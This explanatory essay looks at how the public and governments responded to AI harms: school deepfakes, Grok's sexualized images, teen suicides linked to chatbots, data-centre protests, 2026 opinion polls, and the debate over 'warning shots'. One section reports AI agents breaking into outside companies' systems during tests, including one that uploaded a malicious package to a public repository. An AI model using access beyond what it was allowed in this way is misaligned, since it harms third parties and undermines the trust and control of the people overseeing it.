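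### The school in Westfield

The most detailed case began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. In the summer of 2023, someone used AI to make nude images of female students and shared them with classmates. The school learned of it in October. One 14-year-old said she was among more than 30 victims. The police had no copy of any image, which made it hard to trace the culprits or even to prove what had happened.

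Parents wrote to each other, held meetings and pressed the school to do more, although the images had been made during the holidays and not at school. The 14-year-old started a charity for victims of AI misuse and went to Washington with her mother to meet lawmakers. New Jersey promised a new law. A Democrat and a Republican reintroduced a bill in the House of Representatives against sharing intimate images without consent. The database's editors tagged 21 responses to the case.

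The Westfield case had no known culprit but had almost everything else that tends to produce a backlash. The victims were sympathetic, and one of them spoke publicly. The parents already belonged to the same school community, so they didn't have to find each other. A bill already existed, and neither party had a reason to oppose it. The absence of a culprit may even have helped, because people who might have focused their anger on punishing one student tried to change the law instead. However, the researchers point out that the debate concentrated on whoever had made the images and largely ignored the platforms that let people share them anonymously.

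By the counts above, about 76 of the 90 incidents without a known culprit had no tagged response. Many were scams in which criminals imitated a relative's voice or a celebrity's face, and the victims rarely know each other.

### Harm by governments and harm to powerful victims

Governments that harmed the public with AI faced almost no recorded response. A third of these incidents involved the police, and seven concerned ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. In one of the seven, an innocent Black man in Chicago spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter evidence, until prosecutors dropped the case. The only recorded response was a change in how Detroit's police use facial recognition, after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

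The researchers call this silence worrying but do not explain it. A small group of editors submitted many of the police cases, so the database may include local stories that hardly anyone read. The victims were also criminal suspects, who get less sympathy than schoolgirls. People do not always excuse police technology, as the 2026 backlash against Flock's cameras shows. Drivers can easily imagine being photographed by those cameras, but few people expect the police to mistake them for a murderer.

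Companies seem to have responded differently depending on who the victim was. After its chatbot Tay insulted ordinary users, Microsoft published a blog post and promised to improve. In 2023 an automated Microsoft poll appeared beside a *Guardian* article about a young woman's death and invited readers to guess the cause. The *Guardian* complained, and Microsoft opened an investigation within a month. Two cases are weak evidence, but a newspaper has lawyers and readers that most chatbot users lack.

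Repeated incidents may also shift blame from a person to a company. The database holds 41 Tesla crashes, and reports of such crashes have often blamed the driver. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a journalist noted that it was the third such crash with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. In the same way, reporters treat a data breach as part of a pattern when similar companies have had one.

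### Sexual deepfakes in 2025 and 2026

By May 2025, New Jersey had made it a crime to create and share images like those in the Westfield case, and Congress had passed the Take It Down Act. The act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House passed it 409 to 2, an unusually wide margin for a technology law. The act mostly punishes individuals, and several large technology companies supported it.

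At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. The company xAI owned both Grok and X, so it developed and deployed the chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

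Within weeks of people using Grok to make images that undressed real people, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations. The British government rushed a ban on creating such images into force. X first limited image generation to paying customers, then said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people. Most of the reaction came from officials, and no large protest movement had formed.

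The Grok case is a counterexample to the idea that the response is weaker when the culprit is known. Grok also posted its images publicly, where any journalist could count them, whereas the Westfield images had circulated in private chats. Regulators could also use laws that had not existed in 2023.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Two American lawsuits drew national attention to chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died that April, sued OpenAI. They quoted long passages from his conversations with ChatGPT, which gave them more direct evidence than most people harmed by software have had.

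The second suit, filed by the Raines, had a much larger effect. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots, and a Senate subcommittee heard from bereaved parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month. In October Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, less than seven weeks after the Raines sued. The state acted this quickly in large part because a state senator had introduced the bill in January, months before the suit.

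Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found a similar jump in Google searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero through three years of prominent warnings about AI and rose only when the press covered the suicide stories in late August 2025. They attribute the rise partly to how easily people can imagine the harm, since most adults remember being an unhappy teenager and many have children.

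The same paper reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the most effective at making people want to act, and messages about human extinction were the least effective in every demographic group. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a third works for a campaign agency. They have an interest in finding a message that works, but this interest does not obviously favour one message over another.

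Bereaved parents led the response to teenage suicides linked to chatbots, more through courts and hearings than street protest. The deaths of a few named teenagers had more effect than the very large number of conversations in which chatbots handled suicidal thoughts badly. OpenAI has since argued in court that one of those teenagers, Adam Raine, misused ChatGPT, so a jury may have to decide how to divide the blame between him and the company.

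### Data centres

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have caused the most sustained protest, and no single incident started it. Residents object to noise, water and land use, and above all higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 states that opposed projects between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects.

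In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre, though the developer then tried to build it outside the city's control. That October, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. By autumn 2026, many candidates from both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

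In polls by Quinnipiac University, the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre in their community rose from 65 percent in March 2026 to 72 percent in September, a larger rise than chance would normally produce. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and that more opposed them locally. Some of this opposition has little to do with AI, because people tend to resist any large industrial building near their homes. In an earlier poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest worry as AI improves, 24 percent chose blackouts and 21 percent chose lost jobs.

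The harm from a data centre, like the harm from Flock's cameras, falls on neighbours who can meet, and a council or zoning board can stop it. Opponents also give up nothing by objecting, since they can use ChatGPT whether or not the data centre is in their town.

### Models that entered outside systems during tests

The disclosures that began in July 2026 look most like the warning shot that some people had expected. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that neither company knew at first. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems. The victims were mostly organizations,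 and no company reported any physical injuries.

The news spread well beyond specialists. In September, leading companies, including Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news of those calls. The question was about the calls, so the share who knew about the break-ins could be lower.

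There has been little protest. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows what the caption calls "a small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Other protests may have taken place, but none had reached the scale of the data centre campaigns by the autumn.

President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to voluntary measures, including outside assessments of their models and stricter internal controls, but no new federal rule accompanied the deal. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen had called for mandatory safeguards and testing. The break-ins may have legal consequences in Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that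 the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

The response to the break-ins was stronger than harm to a few companies would normally bring, but weaker than the response to the teenagers' deaths. There was no grieving family to testify, and the break-ins mattered mostly for what they suggested about future systems. The companies also disclosed their own failures and joined the calls for safeguards, so journalists had less of a cover-up to expose.

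### Opinion before and after July 2026

Polls can show the effect of the July disclosures only if the same pollster asked the same question before and after them, and few pollsters did. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys and gives the dates and wording of each. The dates matter because Pew published one result in mid-September, when the break-ins were in the news, but had done the interviews in the last week of June, before the disclosures.

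Most of the table's other figures come from these sources:

- YouGov (2026), for a poll with *The Economist*, and the RealClearPolling article, for a Fox News poll
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), from a commercial pollster that paid for its own survey
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, for the AP-NORC poll

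| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% |
| 9–11 May | *Economist*/YouGov | AI development is moving too fast | 71% |
| 18–19 June | Verasight | Support independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% |
| 22–28 June | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% |
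| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 39% |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 53% |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac | Support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| 9–13 October | ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos | AI is bad for society | 57% |

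Quinnipiac offers the best comparison because it asked the same question before and after July. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives went from 55 to 53 percent, and the share expecting more good than harm was 34 percent both times. There is no sign in either figure that the break-ins changed these expectations.

The other rows do not reliably show a trend because the polls sampled people differently. Fox surveyed voters, YouGov drew its sample from people who had signed up to take surveys, and AP-NORC recruited at random from the whole adult population. Alarm appears to rise from Fox's 59 percent in January to AP-NORC's 64 percent in September, but it appears to fall if the comparison starts with YouGov's 71 percent in May. The differences in sampling could account for either change.

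Poll results also depend on the answer options. Reuters/Ipsos found 39 percent with a negative view of AI's impact on society in September, and ABC found 57 percent three weeks later. Half the respondents in the Reuters poll were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad. Support for a slowdown varies in the same way. In September, 55 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI would be a good thing, while 77 percent told Quinnipiac, which offered four options about the pace of development, that companies should slow down or stop.

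In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the negative share rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the series began in March. The September sample was about 1,300 people, so chance alone could produce a three-point change. The first disclosures were already public before the rise, and companies called for a slowdown in September, so even a real increase might reflect those calls.

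Some longer trends are clearer, but they began earlier. Concern already outweighed excitement by two to one when Pew first asked in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026. Most of that shift had happened by 2023, when 52 percent were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports growing concern among the young, especially over jobs. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year, and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30.

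Worry about AI has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed level, at 45 and then 44 percent. A change of government probably explains part of this, as it did with surveillance. A frightening incident would probably raise concern on both sides, unless each side had heard a different account of it.

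The public was already worried about the danger that the break-ins revealed. In the summer of 2025, a year earlier, 58 percent were very or extremely concerned about cyberattacks that use AI, according to Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*. In the October 2026 ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, more than saw a high risk of mass job losses (65 percent) or human extinction (33 percent). The two polls asked questions too different to show whether concern about hacking had changed. Even after the disclosures, more people told Quinnipiac that they worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

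These polls therefore show no change that can be confidently attributed to the July incidents. The only clear rise on a repeated question is about data centres, and electricity prices explain that rise better than the incidents do.

The polls may still have missed an effect, because pollsters mostly ask what people think of AI and seldom ask how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Support for safety rules was already so high in June, at 89 percent for independent review and 80 percent for letting the government block a risky system, that it had almost no room to rise. The importance people gave AI had much more. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. An incident could have moved AI up that list without changing any figure in the table.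 Journalists called AI a key issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but they gave data centres and jobs as the reasons.

Neither American party had gained an advantage from AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A politician who took up the issue could hope to win voters, but nobody has yet shown that it decides many votes.

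### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control expect governments to act after a frightening incident. They can point to the *Exxon Valdez* spill and thalidomide, which both led to new laws. On this view, arguments about future danger persuade few people, but a failure everyone can see will persuade most and give politicians a reason to stand up to the industry.

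Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replies that incidents persuade only people who are already prepared for them. People who have heard that AI systems may act against their makers' wishes will see a break-in by an AI agent as confirmation, while others will see a software fault, a careless company or a publicity stunt. On this argument, campaigners need to explain what such an event would mean before it happens, because the public will not otherwise be able to interpret it.

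Elmore has a stake in this conclusion because it is a reason to support campaigning now. The conclusion may also be hard to disprove, because anyone can say after a failed warning that the public was unprepared. But it agrees with research on focusing events, which suggests that rival groups compete to define what an event means. The events of 2026 also give it some support. The president had already dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, and the break-ins led the White House to a voluntary agreement with the industry. But preparation was not the only thing missing. Most Americans wanted independent review of powerful systems before the first disclosure, so more public agreement would not necessarily have produced a law.

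Others object that past disasters are the wrong comparison for AI. Oil spills and birth defects are obvious harms, and the technologies that caused them change little while legislators debate. Thalidomide, for example, was just as dangerous when West Germany tightened its drug approvals as when the scandal began. AI companies release new models every few months, so rules written after one incident may be designed for systems that no longer exist. Governments also see AI, unlike thalidomide, as a contest with rival countries. In September 2026, 69 percent of Americans agreed that staying ahead of China in AI was important.

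A serious but survivable incident can also reassure people. If a company detects a break-in, reports it and repairs the damage, its defenders can say that the safeguards worked. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, made a related argument in 2022. Soares wrote that Covid-19 had given governments an enormous warning about dangerous pathogens, and they still had not banned the research that makes viruses more infectious.

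These objections do not rule out every precedent. Three Mile Island led to much stricter nuclear regulation, even though its operators contained most of the danger. The main difference from AI may be that the United States already had a nuclear regulator with the authority to write new rules, so Congress did not have to pass a law first. No American agency had comparable authority over AI in 2026. The European Union does have such powers, and its officials were preparing investigations.

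Trippenbach and colleagues studied how the public responded to warnings about AI that came without any incident. They looked at the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety's statement that May comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November. All three got a great deal of press coverage, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, the share of people worried about losing control of AI held at about 60 percent, and no mass movement appeared.

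The paper gives three reasons for the lack of response. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond poorly to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Psychological research supports each reason, but the paper does not test them on people who had heard the AI warnings. A simpler explanation is that most people did not see what they could do about the danger. Searches are also a crude measure of concern, because Google reports them on a relative scale, where a later spike can make earlier interest look like nothing.

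By September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most of those who wanted action wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Yet protests remain small unless a data centre is planned nearby, so Trippenbach and colleagues' central claim, that fear of extinction alone does not lead people to protest, still holds.

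The July disclosures only partly test the warning-shot idea. These polls and official actions cover only about four months after the disclosures, while the limit on bulk collection of phone records came two years after Snowden's leaks. The disclosures also hurt companies, not people. Someone who expects a warning shot to work can reasonably reply that the real one has not happened yet, though they could say the same after any incident that failed to change the law.
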